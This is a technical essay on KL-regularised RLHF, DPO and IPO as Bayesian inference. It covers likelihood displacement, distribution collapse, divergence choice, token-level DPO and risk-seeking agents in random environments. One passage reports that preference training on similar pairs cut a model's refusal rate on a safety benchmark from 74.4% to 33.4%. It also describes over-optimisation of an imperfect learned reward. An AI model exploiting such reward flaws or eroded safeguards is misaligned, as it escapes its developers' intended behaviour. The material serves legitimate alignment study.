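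Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small datasets often make them look so. If 80% of people prefer one reply and three people chosen at random vote, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With only one vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used DPO to train a small policy that had three possible replies. The training data was three comparisons, in which the first reply beat the other two and the second beat the third. DPO put all the probability on the first reply at every penalty strength they tried.

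In theory RLHF has the same problem, since it has the same optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its outputs finite and moderate. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

The sentiment experiment used labels of this kind, since the reply with the higher classifier score was always labeled as preferred. An exact fit to such labels would not have depended on β. The DPO models that stayed close to the reference must therefore have done so partly because of something outside the formula, such as the limits of the network or the length of training.

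The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with p(y), the probability that y beats a reply drawn at random from the source of the training pairs. The best policy is then

π(y) = π0(y) exp(p(y)/β) / Z.

This has the same Bayesian form as before, but the reward now lies between 0 and 1. The ratio between two replies' probabilities can therefore change by a factor of at most exp(1/β). The loss for one comparison is also simple:

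( log(π(yw)/π0(yw)) − log(π(yl)/π0(yl)) − 1/(2β) )².

When one reply always beats another, widening the gap between them always lowers DPO's loss, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β) and rises if the gap grows further. If the two replies are equally likely under the reference model, DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 100% for every β, while IPO's gives it 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

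### Replies that the pairs leave out

J contains a KL penalty that covers every reply the model might give. The DPO loss has no such term, and uses the reference model only to compute probabilities for the replies in the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) points out that multiplying the model's probabilities for both replies in a pair by the same number leaves the loss unchanged.

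Suppose the dataset for the four-reply example compares only A with D. At β = 1, the DPO loss is minimised whenever D is 0.40 times as probable as A. The target meets this condition, with A at 0.246 and D at 0.099. So does a model that gives A and D a tenth of those probabilities and divides the remaining 97% between B and C in their original ratio. But J, the measure DPO is supposed to optimise, is 0.41 for this second model, compared with 0.71 for the target and 0.52 for the reference model, so training that reaches the second model makes J worse. IPO has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique when the pairs can include every reply the reference model can produce, and show that there are infinitely many optima when one reply is missing.

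In practice, training often moves probability to replies outside the pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study cases in which the loss falls while the preferred replies become less probable, which they call likelihood displacement. They tested this with a single prompt and one-token replies. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

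They trace the effect to the way a network represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and training on a pair moves the model towards the preferred token's vector minus the other one's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including their negative meaning. What remains may point towards an unrelated token or one that means the opposite. For longer replies, there is a comparable effect when the network's internal representations of the two replies are similar.

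This displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two replies had the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred replies. They report similar displacement with IPO in the single-token tests, so a bounded reward doesn't solve the problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on held-out test data, where both the chosen and the rejected replies became much less probable after DPO. It also attributes the pattern to the similarity of the replies in current preference datasets.

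The DPO loss contains no signal in favour of a good reply that nobody compared, so any change in that reply's probability is a side effect. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) overstates this limitation in a theorem, which says that a gradient step on the loss leaves a reply's probability unchanged if the reply never appears in the pairs. This can't be true of a network whose replies share parameters, since "Yes" gained probability from comparisons between "No" and "Never".

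### How the choice of pairs shapes the optimum

DPO reaches the same target no matter how the pairs are sampled, provided that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover all replies, data are unlimited and the model can represent any distribution. Recent work examines what happens when one of these conditions fails.

Real preferences may not fit any single set of rewards. Suppose that 90% of people prefer a first reply to a second, 90% prefer the second to a third, and 90% prefer the third to the first. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the replies equal rewards, and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. If nearly every pair compares the first reply with the second, the best fit gives the first a reward about 2.2 higher than the second, and DPO strongly favours it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes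 LLM Alignment*. With four replies, some preferences have a clear order from best to worst, but the sampling alone determines whether the best reply ranks first, second or third.

Pan and colleagues give a formula for the optimum that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen and rejected replies are independent draws from two distributions, πw and πl, the DPO optimum is proportional to

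π0(y) (πw(y)/πl(y))^(1/β).

The implicit reward is then the log of the ratio between a reply's probability among the chosen replies, πw, and its probability among the rejected ones, πl. At β = 1, if the rejected replies come from the reference model, π0 and πl cancel, so DPO's optimum is πw, the same as for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen replies made the tuned model better, while changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. The assumption of independence is strong, though, because datasets usually pair two answers to the same prompt and choose the winner by comparing them.

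A network that can't represent every policy causes a different problem, even with unlimited and perfectly accurate data. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then fits the implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Their example has three replies with rewards 2, 3 and 1, all equally likely under the reference model. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the replies weights of exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can't make the first reply more likely without making the second less likely.

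Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the first reply with the third. The first usually wins, so DPO increases θ. At β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, which lowers the probability of the best reply from 33% to 30% and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.97. Maximising J with the same policy would instead set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to 2.02.

Reinforcement learning and DPO can produce different policies because maximising J minimises KL(π, π*), whereas DPO matches choice probabilities on the pairs in its dataset. Both lead to π* when the network can represent it exactly. Otherwise, only the reinforcement learning objective can be described as variational inference. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a variant with extra variables that account for the part of the reward that the network can't express. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences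 more often than DPO did.

Repeated training can also undo the restraint β is meant to provide. Developers often collect new pairs from the latest model and make that model the new reference. If the rewards stay fixed, n rounds at β have the same target as one round at β/n. In the four-reply example, four rounds at β = 1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.25, which gives D a probability of 98% instead of 10%.

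Chen and colleagues analyse such loops for IPO and DPO. They prove that IPO eventually puts all the probability on the top reply when preferences have a consistent order and each model becomes the next reference. If preferences are circular, the model can keep cycling. They also simulated 3,000 rounds of IPO on preferences derived from human ratings of sets of four replies. Of the sets they kept, 4,924 had a consistent order and 118 were circular. In the ordered sets, variety fell almost to zero when the reference followed the current model closely or the updates were large. Keeping a fixed reference model, or taking some of the pairs from a fixed source, made the loop more stable.

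## What are the reasons for preferring the Bayesian description to the reinforcement learning one?

The penalised objective fits both descriptions, so Korbak and colleagues need further reasons to call reinforcement learning the wrong framework. They cite what happens without the penalty, methods that work without a reinforcement learning objective, and the benefits of separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it.

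### Distribution collapse

Without the KL penalty, the objective is just the average reward, and the best policy gives the highest-scoring output every time. In the four-reply example, it always gives D. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, and every other output gets zero probability.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it is not caused by poor exploration or a faulty reward. Even if training explored every possible output, the model would still end up producing only the top-scoring one. The researchers would not want a model that produces only one text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite reports of reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue, code generation and other tasks.

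In the blog version of the paper, Korbak illustrates the problem with an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues (2021). The reward was 1 for text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for all other text. Countless ordinary sentences earned the full reward, and a second "Paris" earned nothing extra. The trained model's output still had very little variety and repeated "Paris" as often as possible.

This result doesn't follow from the mathematical argument. Every distribution over texts that contain "Paris" has an average reward of 1, including the reference model conditioned on the word. Maximising reward therefore allows collapse but doesn't require it, and training happened to find a repetitive solution among many equally good ones. Repetition makes the word very likely to appear even when the model samples its words at random. If each of ten positions has a 50% chance of being "Paris", the word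 appears in 99.9% of texts. A KL penalty favours one of the equally rewarded solutions, because its target keeps the reference model's proportions among texts with equal rewards. When rewards differ, the remaining variety depends on β, and the penalised target can itself be concentrated on a few outputs.

Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the best output for each input. One of their two reasons for keeping a full distribution anyway is that a model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is. Large models' probabilities are often well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. But the KL-penalised target does not necessarily preserve this calibration. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the first gets a reward 1 higher because raters prefer its style.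 At β = 0.5 the target gives the first answer a probability of 95%, although the raters' taste in style is no evidence that it is correct.

Their other reason is that the single most probable output is often poor. In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding does better by using the whole distribution to choose the candidate with the best expected score. This is a good reason to have a distribution when making the decision, but it doesn't show that the final choice should be random, because the system still outputs one translation.

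### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation without divergence minimisation leads to degenerate models, while divergence minimisation without reinforcement learning works well. They call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one patient has lost speech but can still read, and another can speak but not read, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. By similar reasoning, they credit the success of RLHF to divergence minimisation rather than reward maximisation.

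Their example of a method without reinforcement learning is Generative Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced. Developers write down a target distribution similar to π* and train the model to minimise

KL(π*, π) = Σ π*(y) log(π*(y)/π(y)).

RLHF minimises the reverse KL, KL(π, π*), rather than the forward KL, KL(π*, π). The forward KL is an average over the target's outputs, so it is large when the model rarely produces something that the target produces often. The reverse KL is an average over the model's outputs, so it is large when the model produces things that the target rarely produces. It increases much less when the model misses some of the target's outputs.

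*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible replies, of which the first and third are correct. Each correct reply has a probability of 50% under the target distribution.

| Policy | Reply 1 (correct) | Reply 2 (wrong) | Reply 3 (correct) | Forward KL | Divergence close to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 34.1 |
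| Mostly reply 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 10.3 |
| Mostly reply 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 1.67 | 10.6 |

The exact reverse KL is infinite for all three policies, because each gives some probability to a reply that the target rules out, so the last column uses a divergence close to it. The starting model is best by the forward KL, even though it is wrong a third of the time. By the divergence in the last column, the two policies that are right 90% of the time are far better than the starting model and almost equally good, although one of them hardly ever gives reply 1.

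Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, with the training data as the target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse KL only when the objective includes the KL penalty, which some training with verifiable rewards omits.

Korbak and colleagues say that GDC is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, because the forward KL is an average over the target's outputs and not the policy's. This is true of the objective, but the training procedure looks very similar. Developers usually can't sample from the target, so they sample from the model and correct for the difference. Kruszewski and colleagues give the method that Khalifa and colleagues used, which is called distributional policy gradient. On average, each step moves the parameters in the direction

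E[ (π*(y)/π(y) − 1) ∇ log π(y) ],

where the average is over outputs drawn from π. This is a policy-gradient method, a standard kind of reinforcement learning algorithm, with the term in brackets in place of the reward. That score is high for outputs that the model produces less often than the target does. GDC therefore retains the cycle of attempts and scores that offline DPO avoids.

A more serious weakness of the inference is that GDC's target encodes the developers' preferences as well as the reference model. Without the preferences, the target would be the reference model, and minimising the divergence from it would change nothing. The comparison is therefore between a method that uses only the preferences and methods that combine them with a prior. It supports the claim that preferences alone are not enough and suggests that the reverse KL isn't essential, but it doesn't isolate divergence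 minimisation as the cause of success.

Korbak and colleagues could answer that they doubt the importance of maximisation, not of preferences. But no experiment on the RLHF objective J could remove one and keep the other, because any change to the policy that increases J reduces its divergence from π* by a proportional amount.

### Evidence from theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues made a closer comparison by fixing the target and varying the divergence. Their target is the filtered model, which keeps only correct answers. They approximate it using α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. If p is the filtered model, the score for an output is

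(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap of 10. A wrong answer always scores −1, because its probability under the filtered model is zero. Suppose the model produces a correct proof only a tenth as often as the filtered model would. That proof scores 9 at α = 0, 2.2 at α = 0.5 and 0.002 at α = 0.999. With a low α, training favours correct proofs that the model is neglecting. With α close to 1, all correct proofs get about the same score, and Kruszewski and colleagues show that the method becomes plain reward maximisation with no KL penalty.

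They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. They used about 10,000 problems and held back 200 for testing. During training, a proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. They then sampled 256 attempted proofs for each test problem. In the table below, precision is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage is the share of problems with at least one success in 256 attempts. GRPO is a popular relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

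| Training | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Reward maximisation without a penalty reduced variety. With 16 attempts per problem, the GRPO model solved 162 of the 200 problems at least once, while the starting model solved 173. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times. But its single attempts succeeded far more often than the starting model's, so "degenerate" is a poor description of it. With a reliable check and only 200 training steps, reward maximisation produced a narrower model that was still very useful.

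Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the divergence rather than the target, but their results suggest that the missing penalty mattered more. GRPO with β = 0.1 also corresponds to a reverse KL, yet it covered 174 problems, only three fewer than the best model in the study. Adding the penalty thus recovered 12 of the 15 problems that separated unpenalised GRPO from the best model. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from one task and one starting model. It is unclear whether different divergences have different optima for a given network or only lead training along different paths. They propose testing this by raising α gradually during training. The path would matter if the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout.

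The results complicate the double dissociation. The same algorithm ranges from forward KL to reward maximisation, and moving towards reward maximisation improves precision but reduces coverage. Someone who needs the first answer to be correct would choose a high α, while someone who can check 256 attempts would choose a low one. Reward maximisation therefore accounts for some of the success, at least when success means a correct first answer.

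### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the more fundamental advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates modelling from inference. Modelling here means deciding what distribution the model should have, and inference means finding a way to sample from it. RLHF does the inference by training a network. Filtering the reference model's outputs or adjusting token probabilities during generation can also approximate the same kind of target.

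The Bayesian description makes it easier to tell what has gone wrong when a tuned model behaves badly. The target distribution may fail to capture people's preferences, or training may have failed to match a good target. Korbak suggests that developers could, in principle, sample from the target by some slower method and check whether they like the results before paying for a training run.

The theorem-proving results show how useful the distinction is. The filtered model would be right every time on any problem that the starting model can solve at all, but no trained model got above 73% precision. The shortfall is therefore a failure of approximation, and part of it is a failure to generalise, since the test problems weren't used in training. With unpenalised reward maximisation on open-ended text, by contrast, Korbak argues that reaching the optimum causes the collapse, so better training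 would make matters worse.

Reinforcement learning similarly separates the reward function from the algorithm that maximises it. The Bayesian description adds an explicit formula for the best policy. Korbak says in the blog discussion that people rarely treat the target as something to write down and analyse. But the separation is incomplete when a network can't represent the target exactly, because the choice of divergence then affects which approximation is best.

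Korbak and colleagues also admit that their description offers little guidance on settings such as β and leaves some regularities unexplained. For example, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that during RLHF the average reward is roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the target's average reward is higher by σ²/β and its KL divergence from the reference model is σ²/(2β²). The gain in reward is then σ√(2 KL), which is also linear in the square root of the divergence. But this compares the targets for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues measured successive stages of training.

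### Is variety worth preserving?

The blog version drew objections from researchers who had worked on RLHF. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote Ziegler et al. (2019), agreed that separating modelling from inference is valuable but disputed the case against collapse. He argued that the best action is not random, so a model should often converge on the output that looks best given its beliefs.

Repeated attempts at a problem seem to be a counterexample, because making the same attempt twice doesn't help. Christiano replied that the model should then be rewarded for solving the problem given that its earlier attempts failed. Suppose exactly one of two approaches works, and the more promising one has a 60% chance of being right. Trying that one twice succeeds 60% of the time. Picking between the two with equal probability on each of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time, and trying one and then the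 other always succeeds. Randomness therefore helps a model that can't remember its earlier attempts, but deliberately varying the attempts works better.

This reveals a gap in the argument from collapse. A reward that scores one output at a time can't favor variety across many outputs, however accurate each score is. Something else has to supply the variety. A KL penalty is one option among several, and it preserves whatever variety the reference model has. Christiano saw no reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten usefully different samples, and preferred to reward diversity directly.

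Christiano sees the KL penalty mainly as a practical device that keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up. Jacob Hilton, who co-authored the InstructGPT paper, went further and said that developers can drop the penalty altogether with suitable settings for PPO. PPO itself limits each update by removing the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion.

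Korbak replied that such limits act as implicit KL penalties, so the result can still be seen as an updated prior. But PPO measures each change from the previous version of the model, not from the reference model. If each update can raise a reply's probability by 20%, then 25 updates can take it from 1% to 95%. The limit slows the model's movement away from the reference model but doesn't determine where it ends up. And since almost any policy is the target distribution for some reward, we can't predict the result just by calling it a posterior.

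Another commenter defended the penalty by arguing that people may never be able to give good feedback on goals as complex as telling the truth, and that staying close to existing text offers some protection against optimising for bad feedback. The commenter also argued that if the aim is to predict the world well, the right way to use a predictor is to condition it, as in the safety proposal by Hubinger and colleagues. Korbak added that web text may already roughly match human preferences, in which case the reward model would need to be accurate only on similar text, and that a good Bayesian wouldn't trust the reward model blindly.

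Unreliable feedback is a strong argument for a KL penalty, but it doesn't favour the Bayesian description, because someone who thinks of RLHF as reward maximisation has the same reason to limit how far the model moves. The paper argues something different, that collapse is bad even when the reward is perfect.

Asked about models that interact with search engines or people, Korbak attributed much of the disagreement to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of text. Staying close to the original distribution may be only a means to an end for a decision-maker, but closeness to human text may be valuable in itself for a source of knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The questioner replied that neither the post nor the paper had made this motivation clear, and that if diversity matters, it should be part of the objective.

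## Does the equivalence hold token by token and across steps in an environment?

The identity between the penalised objective and Bayesian conditioning concerns complete replies. When a model only writes text, the identity also holds exactly token by token, provided that each token's probability reflects a forecast of the reward still to come. An agent, meaning a model that acts over several steps by calling tools, browsing or talking to someone, also receives responses that it doesn't control. If those responses are random, conditioning on reward and maximising the penalised reward lead to different policies.

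### The forecast behind each token

Let s be a prefix, the part of a reply written so far. Its probability under the target is the sum over all replies that begin with it:

π*(s) = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z = π0(s) E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z.

The average here is over the ways in which the reference model would finish the reply. If we define

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s],

then π*(s) = π0(s) exp(V(s)/β) / Z. The probability of the next token a is the probability of the longer prefix sa divided by that of s. Z cancels, which leaves

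π*(a | s) = π0(a | s) exp( (V(sa) − V(s)) / β ).

Each token's probability is multiplied by exp(ΔV/β), where ΔV is the change in V when that token is added. V is β log Z before the first token and r(y) once the reply is finished, so the factors for all the tokens multiply to exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the factor for the whole reply.

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the average future reward from a given position. V is a "soft" value function, which lies between the average reward and the highest reward still reachable. It is close to the average when the penalty is strong and to the maximum when the penalty is weak. For the filtered model, exp(V/β) is the chance that the reference model goes on to pass the check, and a token that doubles this chance becomes twice as likely as under the reference model.

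Suppose each reply in the four-reply example is two tokens long, with A and D sharing one first token and B and C sharing another. After the first token of A and D, the reference model's average reward is 0.06, because the model nearly always continues with A. After the first token of B and C, the reward is always 1.

| β | V after the A/D token | V after the B/C token | Target probability of the A/D token |
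|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 2.02 | 1 | 0.98 |

The reference probability of the A/D token is 0.51. At β = 0.25 it rises to 0.98 because of D alone, since A has no reward. After that token, the reference model generates D only one time in 51, but the tuned model generates it 99.97% of the time. Exact conditioning therefore requires the first token's probability to account for the reward reachable through the second. Whether this lookahead amounts to pursuing a goal is a separate question.

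A forecast of the ordinary average reward isn't enough. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an objective for each token whose best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(Q/β) and rescales them. Q is the average future reward if the reference model writes the rest of the reply. In the example at β = 0.25, this rule lowers the probability of the A/D token from 0.51 to 0.02 and gives an average reward of 1.05, compared with 2.97 for the target. The rule would be right if the reference model were going to finish the reply.

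The KL penalty also splits up by token, because the divergence between two models over whole replies is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the tuned model writes. Of the 4.46 nats at β = 0.25, about 0.59 come from the first token and the rest from the second. Young, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the per-token and whole-reply penalties agree when there is no discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) states that if the total reward depends only on the finished output, the best step-by-step policy samples outputs from the reweighted distribution.

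### DPO at the level of tokens

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole reply as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it with each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the only effect of an action is to append a token. If r(s, a) is the reward for adding token a to prefix s, the best policy satisfies

β log( π*(a | s)/π0(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s),

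where V now counts only rewards still to come and is zero after the last token. When the whole reward arrives with the last token, this is the multiplication rule above.

Summing the equation over the tokens in a reply cancels all the intermediate values. The total reward is then V at the prompt plus β times the sum of the tokens' log ratios. V at the prompt is the same for two replies to that prompt, so it cancels when they are compared, as β log Z did before. The result is the ordinary DPO loss, because the log probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

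Under the new derivation, each token's implicit reward measures how much that token changed the forecast. At the target for β = 0.25, the first token of reply A has an implicit reward of 0.16 because D was still possible after it, and the second has one of −2.02 because it ruled D out.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, where a Q-function gives the value of each action in each state. This holds even for a network with random weights, as does the earlier result that every policy is the best one for some reward. Their conclusion is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to forecast anything people care about.

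Their experiments used Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant hoped for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary to describe an offer of 250,000 for a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the incorrect words, although the training data only compared whole summaries. This suggests that DPO can learn which tokens make a summary better or worse, but the evidence consists of a few hand-picked examples.

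They also tested beam search, which extends several promising partial replies at once to look for the most probable complete one. Under the target distribution, the most probable reply is the one with the highest r(y) + β log π0(y), so the search favours replies that have high reward and are likely under the reference model. In the four-reply example at β = 1, that reply is B, not D. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial summaries raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more made the results worse and the summaries much longer, which they interpret as over-optimising an imperfect learned reward.

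The same paper offers an explanation for why preferred replies often become less probable during DPO. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own replies, equals −β KL(π0, π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. In the four-reply example at β = 1, the average is −0.19, although three of the four replies become more probable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies first. Those replies then resemble the model's own samples, so their log probability should fall on average. In the experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected replies both declined after such fine-tuning, while the implicit rewards of preferred replies stayed above zero without it. The target itself may therefore cause some of the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

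### Conditioning on luck

In text generation, the next state is certain once the model has chosen a token. When the model interacts with an environment, the same action may have different results, because a search engine or a customer may respond in several ways, or a measurement may be noisy. We then have to consider trajectories, which are complete sequences of the model's actions and the environment's responses.

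Suppose an agent has two actions, which the reference model chooses equally often. The safe action always yields a reward of 1. The gamble yields 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.4. With β = 1, conditioning the trajectories on reward gives the safe action a weight of exp(1) = 2.72 and the gamble a weight of 0.1 × exp(4) + 0.9 × exp(0) = 6.36, so the gamble gets 70% of the probability.

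The KL-penalised objective has a different optimum. No policy can change how often the gamble succeeds, so only the gamble's average reward matters. The weights are exp(1) = 2.72 for the other option and exp(0.4) = 1.49 for the gamble, so the optimal policy chooses the gamble 35% of the time.

| β | Gamble, by conditioning | Average reward | Gamble, KL-penalised optimum | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
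| 10 | 48.7% | 0.71 | 48.5% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.58 | 35% | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.40 | 8% | 0.95 |

The unmodified reference model would earn a reward of 0.70. At β = 1, conditioning on high reward therefore produces an agent that earns less than the reference model, and weakening the penalty lowers its reward further.

This happens because conditioning changes the agent's actions and the environment's responses together. Among the reweighted trajectories that contain the gamble, 86% are wins, but an agent that copies the actions from these trajectories still wins only 10% of the time. Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent can influence the dynamics of its environment, and warns that it leads to risk-seeking behaviour. Holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary corrects the mistake. The value of an action is then its reward plus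 the ordinary average of V over the possible next states. The log of an average of exponentials remains correct for the agent's own later choices, because the agent can carry them out.

Part of the Bayesian description still holds after this correction. With whole trajectories in place of replies, J still equals β log Z minus β times the divergence from the posterior, but the divergence can no longer reach zero. In the example, log Z is 1.51 and the best attainable J is 0.74, so the closest policy is still 0.77 nats from the posterior. Levine calls this structured variational inference, and *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) derives its planning objective in the same way, with next states drawn from the real environment. So the penalised optimum approximates the conditioned distribution, and in a random environment it can be far from that distribution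 even with unlimited training and a perfectly flexible network.

Randomness here includes anything the agent can't see. The gamble could be a guess at which of ten cities a user lives in. The city is fixed, but an agent that doesn't know it still has only a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. Even ordinary preference tuning has a random element, the prompt. Conditioning prompts and replies jointly on reward would favour prompts that are easy to answer well. RLHF avoids this by reweighting the replies to each prompt separately, with a different Z for each prompt. A tool that always returns the same result for the same call, such as a calculator, causes no difficulty.

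The log ratio between the best policy and the reference model also means something different in a random environment. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that, multiplied by β, it equals the optimal advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's overall prospects in that state. For the gamble at β = 1, this is 0.40 − 0.74 = −0.34 whether the gamble wins or loses, because it measures how good a bet the action was. It can therefore be used to score an agent's steps without a separate model of the environment's randomness.

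But the sum of these ratios no longer equals the total reward minus a constant, because luck also contributes to the total. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally, but their derivation assumes that each action has only one possible result. Suppose we train with DPO at β = 1 on pairs of one safe trajectory and one gamble, labeled by a judge who prefers outcomes according to the Bradley–Terry model. DPO gives the gamble a probability of 34%, close to the optimum of 35%. Raising the jackpot from 4 to 40 raises the optimum to 95%, but DPO stays at 34%, because the judge was already almost certain to prefer a win and the larger prize barely changes the comparisons.

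In a comment on the blog version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, the reader who asked about search engines and dialogue argued that the best policy there is no longer just the correct distribution over outputs, because the environment's observations also matter. Korbak replied that the policy can still be seen as a set of distributions over actions, one for each state, and that without a penalty each would collapse onto a single best action, which is arguably what one wants in reinforcement learning.

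Korbak's decomposition is correct, but it doesn't restore the equivalence. The right distribution for each state depends on the values of the states that may follow, averaged in the ordinary way over the environment's responses. Conditioning the reference trajectories on reward gives the wrong distribution wherever some actions are riskier than others.

### Environments that the agent has to learn about

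The gamble example assumes that the agent knows the odds. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) objects that the usual "RL as inference" methods ignore an agent's uncertainty about its environment, even though they use words such as "posterior".

Their simplest problem has one uncertain action among many. The first action always gives a reward of 1, the second always gives either 2 or −2, and the rest give 0.999. The agent chooses repeatedly and initially considers 2 and −2 equally likely for the second action. It should try that action once, then keep choosing it if the reward is 2 or switch to the first action if the reward is −2. In the second case it loses 3 compared with an agent that knew the answer, so its average loss is 1.5. A method that weights actions by their expected reward assigns the second action an average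 of 0 and is therefore least likely to choose it. With more alternatives, the agent takes longer to try it. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the loss from soft Q-learning, a standard method of this type, grows in proportion to the number of actions even at its best setting.

In another test, DeepSea, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a square grid and falls one row at each step, moving left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, and the only reward is in the bottom-right corner, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. Each extra row roughly doubles the number of attempts an agent needs if it explores at random. Soft Q-learning scaled badly, both with a table of values and with a neural network. Thompson sampling and K-learning, which track uncertainty, did much better. Thompson sampling draws a plausible environment at random and acts optimally for it, while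 K-learning adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

K-learning does something closely related to the mistake in the gamble example. It takes the log of an average of exponentials over the agent's uncertainty about an action's value, which makes the agent optimistic about unfamiliar actions. This optimism is useful when the agent can learn an action's value by trying it. Suppose the gamble is a machine that either always pays 4, with probability 0.1, or never pays. Over 100 plays, always choosing the safe action earns 100. Trying the machine once, and staying with it only if it pays, earns 129 on average. If each play is instead an independent draw, the agent learns nothing about the next play from a win.

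This criticism applies to methods that replace an uncertain reward with its current average. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that such methods perform very well in problems where efficient exploration is not the main difficulty. The criticism doesn't apply to the objective J when one trajectory contains all 100 plays and the agent remembers the earlier results, because V then includes the benefit of finding out how the machine works.

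### Sampling an agent's trajectories from the posterior

*Agentic Monte Carlo* applies the Bayesian description directly to agents. Outsiders can't change the weights of many of the strongest models, which are available only through an interface. The paper's method, AMC, leaves the weights fixed and tries to sample from the posterior over trajectories, π0 times exp(r/β).

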